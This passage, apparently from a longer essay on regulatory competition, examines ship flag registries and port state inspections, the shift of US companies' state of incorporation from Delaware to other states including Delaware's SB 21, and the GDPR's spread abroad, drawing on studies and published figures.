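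Inspectors then got better at targeting risky ships. At first they largely left a ship alone for six months after an inspection, whatever its condition. SWZ Maritime, a Dutch trade magazine, describes how the Paris MoU introduced a "target factor" to decide which ships to inspect first. Under a fuller system that followed in 2011, inspectors now check low-risk ships only every two or three years, and high-risk ships every five or six months. A good record therefore saves an owner time, and the flag counts towards the ship's risk rating.

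The Paris MoU also began publishing a black list of flags with poor records, and later expanded it into white, grey and black lists. These cover every flag with at least 30 inspections over three years. For a flag with N inspections, the expected number of detentions is 0.07N, based on a detention rate of 7%, and the margin allowed for chance on either side is 0.5 + 1.645√(N × 0.07 × 0.93). A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list, and the rest go on the grey list.

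Panama, for example, had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025, so the yardstick implies 401 detentions, with a margin of about 32 either way. The limits were therefore 369 and 433, and Panama's 338 detentions were below the lower limit, which put it on the white list. In the lists published a year earlier, Panama was on the grey list because its 390 detentions exceeded the white-list limit of 377 (Paris MoU, 2025).

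### Surveyors, insurers and charterers

Classification societies, private organisations that set technical standards for ships and survey ships against them, do much of the checking. Many flag states authorise them to issue safety certificates on their behalf. The shipowner pays the society and can switch to another if the first is too demanding. To counter this, the Paris MoU ranks the societies by the same formula it uses for flags. A society that certifies bad ships therefore risks a poor public ranking and more inspections for its other customers.

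Shipowners also faced pressure from customers, insurers and dockside unions. According to O'Keefe, many charterers, the companies that hire ships to carry their cargo, had become selective about flags by the end of the 1990s. Insurance could be prohibitively expensive for ships under some flags of convenience, and unions singled out others for industrial action. Because a detained ship delivers its cargo late, port inspections gave charterers a selfish reason to avoid unsafe ships, even when the harm from an accident would fall on strangers. The published lists showed them which flags' ships were likely to be detained.

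In *Flagging Standards*, a book on environmental, safety and labour rules at sea, DeSombre (2006) argues that states, international organisations and private groups offset the savings from low standards by excluding low-standard ships from the benefits of world trade. This pressure forced open registries to raise their standards, while traditional countries lowered theirs somewhat by creating second registries. DeSombre calls the result a race to the middle. Barrows (2009) is more optimistic, as the title of his chapter on ship safety, *Racing to the Top . . . at Last*, suggests.

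### Did inspections make ships safer?

The most direct evidence comes from ships that were inspected more than once. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, used 4,080 records from Swedish inspections between 1996 and 2001. In 874 repeat inspections, inspectors found 63% fewer defects than at the previous inspection. This drop may overstate the effect of inspections. Inspectors pick ships that look risky, some of which would have been repaired anyway, and an owner who did not want to fix a ship could keep it away from Sweden.

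Some owners responded to port inspections by changing their ships' registration. In *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?*, Cariou and Wolff followed 7,500 ships over six years and found that those in relatively bad condition were more likely to switch flag and classification society, which can reduce the chance of another inspection. Vuillemey found that ships were more likely to change their flag, name, owner or operator in the three months after a detention. Since a ship's condition does not depend on its flag, any system that judges ships by flag gives the owners of bad ships a reason to keep switching flags.

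The wider figures still suggest real improvement. SWZ Maritime reports that between 2008 and 2017 Paris MoU inspections fell from about 24,000 to 18,000 a year and detentions from about 1,200 to 700, so the detention rate fell from roughly 5% to 4%. Defects per inspection fell from about 3.3 to 2.3. If ships had stayed the same while inspectors got better at finding the bad ones, both rates should have risen.

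The accident rate for foreign ships in Canadian waters also fell, by 51% between 1991 and 2000, according to O'Keefe. Worldwide, annual ship losses in the 1990s were at least four times higher than in 2021, according to an insurer's review summarised in the Freight News article *Total losses sea dip despite global disruption and uncertainty*. The fleet grew from about 80,000 ships to 130,000 over those three decades, so the loss rate fell by more than 80%. The review attributes the improvement to training, ship design and technology as well as regulation, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects. Safety clearly improved while most tonnage moved to open registries, but it is much less certain how much of the improvement is due to port inspections.

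### Where the large open registries stand now

All the largest open registries are on the current white list. The figures in the table cover 2023 to 2025 and come from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The table also includes Norway and Britain for comparison.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| Bahamas | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% |
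| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% |
| Cyprus | 2,155 | 65 | 3.0% |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| The ten black-listed flags together | 2,424 | 397 | 16.4% |

The six open registries in the table have a combined detention rate of 4.0%, almost exactly the average for all the listed flags. Malta and Cyprus have changed the most. Their ships used to sink several times as often as those of traditional maritime countries, but their detention rates are now close to Britain's. Both joined the European Union in 2004 and had to accept its shipping rules, which put them under a higher authority that Panama and Liberia do not have.

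A place on the white list is a modest achievement, though, because the yardstick is still a 7% detention rate when the average is about 4%, and 40 of the 69 listed flags are white. When inspected, Panama's ships are more than four times as likely as Norway's to be in bad enough condition to be detained. Figures are similar in Asia and the Pacific, where the Tokyo MoU's *Flag performance list 2025* puts the two biggest registries, Panama and Liberia, in its best category, with detention rates of 4.5% and 3.5%.

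Shipowners' own ratings are also favourable. The International Chamber of Shipping, the owners' trade association, found at most one possible weakness among 19 criteria for each of the five largest open registries, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). But the US Federal Maritime Commission announced an inquiry into whether countries compete for registration fees by offering little or no oversight, according to Lloyd's List.

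### Pay and shipbreaking

Ports have done less to protect seafarers' pay. The Maritime Labour Convention, in force since 2013, requires owners to give seafarers a contract and pay them regularly, and port inspectors check for breaches. But the convention sets no binding wage level, so an owner can comply and still save money by hiring from a poorer country. Basic working conditions also remain a problem. The Paris MoU reports that health, medical care and welfare accounted for 10% of the defects its inspectors found in 2025.

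Unions have filled part of the gap by refusing to handle ships whose owners will not sign a wage agreement, a form of pressure that DeSombre studied. Whether low pay counts as a race to the bottom depends on whose interests one considers. A Norwegian sailor who loses his job to a cheaper Filipino crew is worse off, but the Filipino sailors may earn more than they could at home. Unpaid wages and unsafe working hours are easier to condemn because they harm the people who took the jobs.

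Shipbreaking is a clearer failure. Old ships contain toxic materials, and the usual way to scrap them is to run them onto a beach, where workers take them apart by hand. In 2019, close to 90% of scrapped tonnage went to beaches in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, according to Vuillemey. Workers die there every year, and waste leaks into the sea.

Since the end of 2018, the EU has required owners of large commercial ships under its members' flags to scrap them at approved recycling yards. Owners can avoid the rule by changing flag, and many sell the ship to a middleman who registers it under a new flag for its final trip. In Vuillemey's sample, 5% of the ships broken up in 2000 changed flag in their last three months, and none did in 2005. By 2019 the figure was 55%, and well over half of those ships switched to the flag of Palau, a Pacific country on the Paris black list with fewer than 20,000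 people.

EU law bans the export of hazardous waste, including old ships, from EU ports to most poorer countries. Even so, Hakai Magazine's *How the Shipping Industry Sails through Legal Loopholes* describes ships that left Spain and ended up on an Indian beach. Countries agreed on an international ship recycling convention in 2009, but it came into force only in 2025.

Port inspections work so poorly for ships on their way to be scrapped because of the timing. The threat of detention matters to an owner who wants to use the ship again and return to the same ports. On a ship's last voyage, the owner has no future voyages to lose, and the country where the ship ends up wants the steel. The middleman also has little reason to worry about his reputation, since he may own the ship for only a few weeks.

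### The shadow fleet

Since 2022, more ships have been operating beyond the reach of strict ports. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the G7 countries and the EU barred their shipping companies and insurers from handling Russian oil sold above a set price. Exporters turned to ageing tankers with obscure owners and little-known insurers. Similar ships were already carrying Iranian and Venezuelan oil. Together, these ships are known as the shadow fleet or dark fleet.

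Many of these ships pass close to European coasts without stopping. International law gives coastal states only limited powers over foreign ships that are passing through, so a ship can endanger a coast without ever being boarded by that country's inspectors. At its May 2026 meeting, the Paris MoU's committee acknowledged that port state control can do little about ships that avoid its members' ports, according to Crew Mirror's *Paris MoU Targets Fraudulent Certificates in Maritime Sector*.

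Some ships lack even a lax flag state. Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* reports that the Paris MoU is alarmed by "false flag" ships, which claim a country's flag without its knowledge and carry fake registration papers. The Tokyo MoU treats every ship it inspected under the flag of Sint Maarten, a Caribbean island, as fraudulently registered. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, is working on registration guidelines that should help prevent such fraud, but UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) notes that the guidelines will not be mandatory.

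Sanctions created most of the demand for this fleet, so its growth is weak evidence that competition between registries lowers safety standards. Its owners are mainly trying to keep selling oil, and they can because large buyers outside the sanctions, such as India and China, have kept importing it. A ship that loses access to European ports and insurers can still make money on routes to those buyers, and its owner can then also save money by maintaining it poorly.

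The shadow fleet also makes the Paris figures harder to interpret. They cover only ships that call at members' ports, so the average can improve when an unsafe ship stays away. IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* gives a detention rate of 9.07% for the Black Sea, the highest since that region adopted its current inspection system. The Paris rate was 4.18%, but inspectors in the two regions see different ships and may not be equally strict.

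### A middle and an outside

DeSombre's "race to the middle" best describes what happened to ships that need access to strict ports. The big open registries went from mostly poor safety records to average ones, while the traditional countries relaxed their rules on crews and taxes but stayed ahead on safety. Ships under almost every kind of flag also became less likely to sink, so Barrows's "race to the top" fairly describes safety at sea, but not pay or shipbreaking.

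A second market has formed, in which registries serve owners whom Liberia's standards would exclude or who need a flag for only a few voyages. These registries have little reason to copy Liberia. Even among ships that visit Paris MoU ports, the ten black-listed flags account for about 5% of inspections but a fifth of detentions. Inspectors detain almost a third of the ships they check under Cameroon's flag.

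Panama recently had to choose between the two markets. The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"* reports that the country was criticized for registering substandard ships and shadow-fleet tankers, spent several years on the grey list, and then purged its registry. *Big Three*, also from The Maritime Executive, adds that Panama tightened its checks on new ships and began targeting risky ones before they reached Paris MoU ports. It lost about 5% of its tonnage but returned to the white list and kept about 15% of the world market. The ships it removed could stay in business without improving, because their owners could look for a less demanding registry or use a false flag, and trade between ports that would still accept the ships.

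## What happened to shareholder protection once companies could choose their state?

An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever its offices, factories and customers are. That state's law governs the company's internal affairs, meaning the relations between its managers, directors and shareholders. It determines, for example, when shareholders can sue a director and how far managers may go to resist a takeover. Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, note that the choice of state affects nothing else. Pollution rules and labour law depend on where the company operates.

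Each company pays its chosen state an annual franchise tax. Delaware charges even the largest listed companies at most $250,000 a year, but so many companies incorporate there that these taxes and related fees supply more than a quarter of the state's general revenue. Delaware has about a million inhabitants and could not easily replace that money, so its legislators have a strong reason to keep companies from leaving.

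### How New Jersey lost its lead

New Jersey was the first state to win incorporation business on a large scale. From the late 1880s its legislature let companies own shares in other companies, which most states did not allow, and the big industrial trusts reorganised themselves under New Jersey law. By 1894 some other states were loosening their company law because of the rivalry, according to a treatise from that year cited by Kahan and Kamar. Delaware copied much of New Jersey's statute in 1899 and charged lower fees.

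In 1913 Woodrow Wilson, New Jersey's governor and the president-elect, signed seven state laws against monopolies. Companies began to incorporate in Delaware instead. New Jersey repealed most of the laws within a few years, but the companies did not return. By January 1973, 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange were incorporated in Delaware.

New Jersey tightened its laws in 1913 and lost its incorporation business to Delaware, which was laxer, as the theory of a race to the bottom predicts. However, the New Jersey laws mainly protected the trusts' customers and competitors, so the episode is weak evidence about shareholder protection. Delaware's lead also proved durable. Once lawyers across the country knew its law and its courts had decided thousands of disputes, companies benefited from incorporating where so many others had. Its specialist Court of Chancery, where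 judges decide business cases without a jury, also attracted companies.

### Cary, Winter and Bebchuk

William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, began the modern dispute with his 1974 article *Federalism and Corporate Law*. He argued that managers in practice decide where a company incorporates, and that Delaware gives them the law they want because it needs the fees companies pay. In his account, other states then loosen their own law to keep their companies, and shareholders everywhere lose protection. Cary wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

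Ralph Winter, a law professor who later became a federal judge, replied in 1977. He accepted that managers choose the state and that states want fees, but he argued that managers who choose bad law put their own jobs at risk. If a state's law lets managers exploit shareholders, investors will pay less for the shares. The company then finds it harder to raise money, and its low share price attracts a buyer who can profit by taking over and replacing the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs should therefore choose the law that shareholders would have chosen. Roberta Romano added in *Law as a Product* (1985) that companies can trust Delaware because it depends on their fees and is therefore unlikely to turn against them.

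In a 1992 article, Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard argued that Winter was right about some parts of company law and wrong about others. Suppose a rule gives a chief executive benefits worth $10 million but lowers the value of the company's shares by $30 million. If he owns 2% of the shares, he loses $0.6 million on them and comes out $9.4 million ahead. He would need to own more than a third of the company before the rule hurt him. A rule that makes issuing new shares slow and expensive might also cost shareholders $30 million but give him nothing. In that case, his 2% is enough to make him prefer a state without the rule.

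Competition between states may therefore produce good law on most subjects and bad law on the few that managers care about most. Takeovers are the main example, since managers can lose their jobs in them. Laws that make takeovers difficult also weaken the threat that, in Winter's argument, was supposed to keep managers in line. Bebchuk and Ferrell, in *Federalism and Takeover Law*, found that states had given managers more freedom to resist takeovers than even the scholars friendliest to managers recommended.

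### What share prices show

Romano tested the theory by looking at the share prices of 150 companies that changed their state of incorporation, most of them to Delaware. Their prices rose by 4.18% more than movements in the wider market would explain. Later studies found much less. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002) report in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law* that three of the next five studies found gains of about 1%. The largest, covering 294 moves, found a change of −0.15%, too small to distinguish from zero.

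Even a gain of 1% may have little to do with the law. Companies often move as part of a larger plan, and 63 of Romano's 150 were actively buying other companies, which can itself raise the share price. Managers can also schedule the shareholder vote on a move for when the company is doing well. The reason for moving seems to matter too. In the largest study, prices fell when companies moved to strengthen their takeover defences and rose when they moved to limit their directors' liability. That result supports Bebchuk's view of takeovers, but it also suggests that shareholders sometimes welcome laxer law.

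In *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), Robert Daines compared Delaware companies with similar companies elsewhere using Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. From 1981 to 1996, Delaware companies were worth about 5% more and were more likely to receive takeover bids. Supporters of state competition took this as strong evidence for their view.

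Bebchuk and his co-authors pointed out that the premium varied too much for Delaware's law to explain it. The premium fell from 12% in 1986 to 5% in 1987, and rose from 4% in 1991 to 12% in 1992, while the law changed far less. They suspected that the companies choosing Delaware were already different from the others. If moving there really added 5% to a company's value, the companies that stayed away must have had some unusual reason for giving up that gain.

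Subramanian (2004), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, refined Daines's method and found a Delaware premium only among small companies, and only from 1991 to 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98% of his sample by size, had no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002. Mergers provide similar evidence, because when a company buys another from a different state, the target's business in effect moves to the buyer's state. Researchers writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2015), a Columbia Law School site, used mergers from 2001 to 2011 to compare how investors valued different states' laws, and found that investors put no meaningful value on Delaware's.

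Even a lasting premium would not have settled the dispute, because comparing Delaware with Ohio does not show what either state's law would have been without the competition. Delaware's experienced judges and familiar rules could make it slightly better for shareholders than other states, even while competition made every state's takeover law worse.

### What attracts companies

Bebchuk and Cohen (2003), in *Firms' Decisions Where to Incorporate*, asked which laws help a state attract incorporations. They studied 6,530 listed non-financial companies at the end of 1999, of which 58% were incorporated in Delaware. Most of the others were incorporated in the state where they had their headquarters.

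California, which had no antitakeover laws, kept the incorporations of 22% of the companies based there, while Indiana kept 70% and Minnesota 75%. After allowing for other differences between companies and states, Bebchuk and Cohen estimated that a state would keep 23% of its companies if it had no antitakeover laws and 49% if it had the full standard set. States with more of these laws also attracted more companies from elsewhere.

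Pennsylvania, Ohio and Massachusetts had gone further and passed laws that even supporters of state competition considered harmful. Share prices fell when the laws passed, but Bebchuk and Cohen found no sign that the laws drove companies away or attracted them, so these states may have come close to the point where more protection for managers stops attracting companies.

This is the best evidence for Cary's side, because it concerns where companies choose to incorporate. It does not prove that antitakeover laws caused companies to stay. Local managers often lobbied for these laws, and states where many companies already meant to stay may have been more willing to pass them. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the belief that these laws hurt shareholders and that states compete by serving shareholders.

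### Who is Delaware competing with?

Kahan and Kamar reject as a myth the assumption, shared by both camps, that many states were trying hard to attract companies. They calculated that no state except Delaware stood to gain much from attracting listed companies, either in taxes or in work for local lawyers. Other states also made no serious effort to compete. A newcomer would need years to build a court like Delaware's, and politicians in a large state have little to gain from trying. In a later survey, Romano notes that other countries with federal systems of company law have nothing like Delaware.

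Bebchuk and Cohen's figures support much of this. Only ten companies based elsewhere were incorporated in California, and 33 states had attracted fewer than ten each. Apart from Delaware, only Nevada had gained many more companies than it lost, with a net inflow of 154. If Delaware faced so little competition from other states, that competition could not explain much about why its law strengthened or weakened shareholder protection.

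Mark Roe, also at Harvard, argued in *Delaware's Competition* (2003) that the real pressure on Delaware came from the federal government. Congress can replace state company law, a power that Jones (2006) describes as "beyond serious question". Delaware's judges and legislators therefore have to avoid laws so lax that they provoke Congress into acting. In the 1970s, for example, controlling shareholders were forcing out small investors at low prices, and the SEC was considering rules against it. In 1977 Delaware's Supreme Court tightened the state's law on such deals. In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set national rules on audit committees and company loans to executives, matters previously left to the states.

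Roe's argument helps explain why Delaware law never became as lax as Cary feared, but the threat of federal intervention varies with politics. Congress mostly acts after scandals, and managers can lobby it too. The threat does little to restrain Delaware when federal officials have no interest in tightening company law, or to restrain a smaller rival state that Congress barely notices.

### Nevada's offer

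In 2001 Nevada's legislature gave directors and officers much broader protection from lawsuits, making them personally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. The same bill raised the fees that companies pay. In *Market Segmentation* (2012), the law professor Michal Barzuza argued that Nevada was serving a different group of companies, whose managers wanted less exposure to lawsuits than Delaware allowed, rather than trying to copy Delaware. Nevada resembles the small ship registries that accept owners whom Liberia would exclude, except that Nevada companies can sell shares on the same stock exchanges as other companies.

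In a 2014 paper, Barzuza and the economist David Smith found that Nevada companies were 30 to 40% more likely than others to publish accounts that they later had to correct. Shareholders in such companies would seem to need more protection, not less. But companies that already had poor accounts may have chosen Nevada, so the gap does not show that Nevada law made their accounts worse.

In *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value*, Eldar (2017) is unconvinced by the evidence that Nevada law harms share prices. He cites research in which Nevada companies had a higher Tobin's Q than companies in other states, including Delaware. Lawsuits protect shareholders but also cost them money, and for a small company the cost may outweigh the benefit. The problem that undermined Daines's result applies here too, since the higher Tobin's Q may reflect the kind of company that chooses Nevada rather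 than Nevada law.

### Departures from Delaware

The threat to Delaware grew after January 2024, when a judge of its Court of Chancery cancelled a pay package worth about $56 billion for Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla's shareholders voted that June to reincorporate in Texas. TripAdvisor, Dropbox and Roblox chose Nevada, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced a move to Texas in November 2025. Lawyers and journalists called the trend "DExit".

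Texas had begun to compete seriously. It opened specialist business courts in September 2024, and in May 2025 it let listed companies bar shareholders who own less than 3% of the company from suing on its behalf. Tesla adopted the limit at once. Its shareholders then needed more than $30 billion of stock to reach 3%, so almost none could bring such a lawsuit alone. These changes weaken Kahan and Kamar's conclusion that only Delaware makes an effort to attract companies, though only slightly when measured by where companies are incorporated. About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are still incorporated in Delaware, compared with 59% in Bebchuk and Cohen's data from 1999.

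Delaware responded in March 2025 with a law known as SB 21. It mainly concerns deals between a company and its controlling shareholder, who may be tempted to sell the company an asset for too much or buy one for too little. If a shareholder sues over such a deal, a Delaware court may examine whether both the price and the bargaining were fair. Such cases are expensive for the defendants and hard for them to win. In 2024 Delaware's Supreme Court had ruled, in a case about Match Group, that a controlling shareholder could escape this fairness review only if both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved the deal.

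Under SB 21, one of these approvals is enough unless the controlling shareholder is buying out everyone else (Neff, Gerber and colleagues, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*, 2026). If a deal meets the conditions, courts cannot award damages over it or order it undone, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026). The controlling shareholder can therefore rely on approval from a committee of directors he may have helped elect, without asking the other shareholders. SB 21 also limits shareholders' right to inspect a company's records, which they often use to find out whether they have a case.

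The law also covers past deals, unless someone had already gone to court over them by February 17, 2025, the day legislators introduced the bill. Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in the energy company Clearway, challenged the law after suing over a $117 million purchase from Clearway's controlling shareholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* (2026). He argued that the legislature had taken away powers that Delaware's constitution gives the Court of Chancery and had wiped out claims shareholders already held.

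On February 27, 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, 2026). The judges decided only whether the legislature was allowed to pass the law, not whether it was good for shareholders. Two months earlier, the same court had restored Musk's pay package. *Open for Business* (Bell, Kristy and colleagues, 2026) describes these decisions as part of an effort by Delaware's courts and legislators to protect the state's pro-business reputation.

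### Was SB 21 part of a race to the bottom?

The evidence of motive is clearer here than it usually is when a government relaxes a rule to keep business. Potter Anderson (2026), the law firm that defended SB 21 on the state's behalf, writes that legislators passed it amid concern that companies might leave, and that officials stressed the need to safeguard franchise revenue.

Other lawyers describe the law's purpose differently. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) presents it as an effort to restore predictability after rulings such as the one on Match Group, and Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026) calls its protections for directors "common-sense". Firms that advise companies and their directors have an interest in this view, but it has some basis. The two-approval rule for ordinary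 deals was less than a year old when legislators introduced SB 21, so part of the law reversed a recent tightening of the rules.

The two explanations are also compatible, since companies may have threatened to leave because they found the courts unpredictable. The timing suggests that the threat mattered. Delaware's legislators amended the state's company law in the summer of 2024, a few months after the Match Group ruling, without overturning it. They overturned it only in 2025, after more companies had announced moves and the press had reported that Meta was considering one.

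SB 21 is therefore a fairly clear example of a government loosening its rules because rivals threatened to take its business. Swire's distinction between a race to laxity and a race to undesirability applies here, because looser rules don't necessarily leave shareholders worse off. Shareholders could gain if courts had made honest deals too risky. But if controlling shareholders now take more for themselves, the other shareholders will lose, and those losses could take years to appear.

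Evidence from share prices is so far inconclusive. Reincorporation Tracker's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026), an online study of recent moves, finds no significant average change in price, either when companies announced a move (p = 0.60) or when its outcome became known (p = 0.82). There have been few recent moves, so a real effect of 1 or 2% could easily go undetected. The effects of other events can also be mistaken for the effect of a move. Before a correction to the study, Sonoma Pharmaceuticals appeared to have lost 37% of its value on news of its planned move, but the fall came on the day it announced a sale of new shares at a steep discount.

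### When the people who choose also pay

Cary and Winter disagreed largely about how much of the harm from bad law falls on the people who choose it. Winter thought share prices and the threat of takeover would pass most of it back to managers. Bebchuk replied that managers own too few shares for this to work when they have a lot to gain personally.

A listed company also normally needs its shareholders' approval to change states. This is a check on management when investors are independent of it, but it does little when one person controls most of the votes. At TripAdvisor, the controlling shareholder could approve the move to Nevada even if every other shareholder voted against it. Many companies also have a class of shares with extra votes, so a founder might own 15% of a company but hold 55% of the votes. That founder could choose the company's state alone while bearing only 15% of any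 fall in its value.

Investors who buy shares later are better protected. They can see where a company is incorporated and pay less for its shares if they expect Nevada or Delaware law to cost them money. This protection depends on investors understanding the law and on the company needing new money. It doesn't help people who already owned shares when the law changed, such as Clearway's shareholders.

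People outside a company have no vote in it and no shares whose price reflects the harm done to them. Bebchuk argued in 1992 that this was a separate reason to doubt state competition, because managers and shareholders can both gain from law that shifts costs onto creditors or the public. The damage is limited in practice because a company cannot escape pollution or labour law by changing its state of incorporation. With open models, a firm that picks an easily hijacked model is in a similar position to a shareholder, while a victim of someone else's malware is in a similar position to people outside the company.

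## Did strict data-protection law spread abroad or drive business away?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, is harder to avoid by moving than the rules of a strict flag state or state of incorporation, because it covers foreign companies that serve people in Europe. It governs personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent, to use this data, and may collect only what its purpose requires. People can ask to see, correct or delete the data a company holds about them.

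### How the law reaches abroad

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) explains that the law's reach depends on where a website is based and where its visitor is. A website based in the EU must comply wherever its visitors are. A foreign website must comply if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Only a foreign website's dealings with people outside the EU are exempt. The EU's previous law, from 1995, covered a foreign company only if it used equipment in the EU.

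The GDPR would have protected Facebook's users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America because their contracts were with its Irish subsidiary. In April 2018 the company confirmed that it would move about 1.5 billion of them to contracts with its American parent. It promised them similar privacy settings, but they lost the legal right to enforce European standards.

The GDPR also raised the maximum fine for violations. Under the old law, the maximum ranged from €12,000 to €600,000 depending on the country. It is now €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €50 billion worldwide but only €1 billion in Europe therefore risks a fine of up to €2 billion, twice its European revenue. This may be why economists have found that foreign firms sometimes comply more fully than European ones.

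The EU also influences other countries by controlling the transfer of personal data out of its territory. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can issue an adequacy decision, a finding that another country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Companies can then send data there freely. They usually need special contract terms to send data to other countries, which take more work and which a court may find insufficient. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two arrangements for the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance law. A third has been in place since 2023.

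### What changed on websites

When someone opens a web page, the browser often also contacts other companies' servers, for example to load an advertisement or count visitors. These third parties can collect data about the visitor, and many place a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the device later. Peukert and colleagues tracked these connections on 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. The average site contacted about 16 third-party domains, about seven of which set cookies.

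The table shows the estimated jump in the number of connections when the GDPR took effect, for each combination of website and audience. The estimates account for the trends before and after that date and for fixed differences between websites.

| Website and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in third-party domains | Change in those setting cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU website, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
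| EU website, audience elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Foreign website, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Foreign website, audience elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is evidence of a de facto Brussels effect, since these websites cut their connections without a legal duty to do so. But the reduction was less than a third as large as among European websites with European audiences, and by November 2018 the exempt websites were contacting more third parties than before the GDPR. Their cookie use had also returned to its earlier level by October, while websites covered by the law kept theirs lower.

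It is hard to prove that the GDPR caused all of this, because no group of websites was certain to be unaffected. Peukert and colleagues checked one other explanation, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of Facebook data, which broke in March 2018. Connections to Facebook fell much more after the GDPR took effect than after the scandal.

The exempt websites may also have had legal reasons to be careful. Foreign companies were unsure whether the law covered them, and the researchers had to infer each site's audience from its web address, language and traffic. Some sites they classed as exempt could therefore have had European visitors and been trying to avoid a fine. That would still be European influence, but it would tend to fade as companies learned whether the law applied to them.

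### Different rights for different users

Google and Facebook are the usual examples of the GDPR's spread, because both changed their privacy policies for users everywhere in 2018. Frankenreiter tested whether other companies did the same in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022). He collected weekly copies of the privacy policies of 693 popular websites from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these websites, 357 were American or other non-EU services, and the rest served Germany and Britain. He used software to measure how much each policy changed and how much of the GDPR's vocabulary it adopted, then read a sample to see who received the new rights.

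Many of the American services rewrote their policies, but only a small minority gave GDPR-level protection to everyone. Amazon showed American, British and German customers essentially the same information until May 2018, when it changed the policy on its European websites only. Judging by the new European text, Amazon had apparently stopped tracking emails to its customers there. Pinterest gave everyone the same text, but one clause limited rights such as access and deletion to European users. In an article for ProMarket, Frankenreiter calls Google's and Facebook's worldwide changes outliers.

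Other researchers compared firms' American and European privacy policies by hand and reached a different conclusion. They found that 75% of the firms used the same policy in both places, which was consistent with the idea that separate standards are costly to maintain. But a shared policy can mislead, because Americans and Europeans can have different rights under the same wording, as Pinterest's policy shows. Frankenreiter's findings are therefore better evidence of how much protection people get, although a privacy policy is only a promise about what a company does with data.

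His results also fit those of Peukert and colleagues better than they first appear to. Removing an advertising tracker from a web page may change the page for every visitor, so a European rule can affect Americans too. But a company can limit the right to delete data to Europeans with one sentence in its policy. Bradford's condition that a product be hard to divide can therefore hold for only some parts of a service.

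Frankenreiter doubts that cost was the main reason even for the companies that extended protection worldwide. Although Facebook owned WhatsApp, WhatsApp put a new policy on its German website in 2018 and left the policy on its American website unchanged until 2020. Companies may extend protection because they want good publicity or a reputation for privacy, and these motives can weaken when public attention shifts.

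Whether the spread is desirable also depends on why companies follow the foreign rule. If a company does so only because making two versions would cost too much, its customers elsewhere must pay for the strict version even if they would prefer a cheaper one. Similarly, a strict foreign speech law could lead a website to censor people whose own country allows what they wrote. This problem doesn't arise when a company raises its standards because its customers value them.

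### Laws modelled on the GDPR

Other legislatures have copied the GDPR more widely than companies have extended it abroad. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor who tracks privacy laws, counted 132 countries with a data privacy law at the start of 2019 and 162 four years later. These totals overstate the GDPR's influence, because most of the laws are older and some follow earlier European or international models. The increase of 30 countries is a better measure, though some of them might have legislated anyway.

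The content of the new laws is stronger evidence. Brazil's 2018 law is structured like the GDPR, and it also covers foreign companies and lists the legal grounds for using data. China's 2021 law also applies abroad and allows fines of up to 5% of annual turnover. But countries have copied the GDPR selectively. Brazil limits fines to 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil and to 50 million reais per violation, and China's law leaves the state with wide access to personal data. The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law, although California and a growing number of other states have passed their own.

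Adequacy decisions give governments a reason to follow the EU, because their companies gain easier access to European data. Japan obtained one in January 2019 after adopting extra rules on matters such as sensitive data, but those rules protected only data from Europe. A government can therefore satisfy the EU as Amazon did, by keeping a stricter standard for Europeans.

### What the law cost

Few large companies left the European market. Some American newspapers, including the *Los Angeles Times*, blocked European readers rather than comply, but they had little European business to lose. Most others paid to comply. American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, cites a 2017 survey in which more than 40% of firms had spent over $10 million preparing for the GDPR. A 2018 survey put the average cost at $1.3 million a year. Neither figure is a good guide to the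 effect on small firms, for which even a modest legal bill can matter more.

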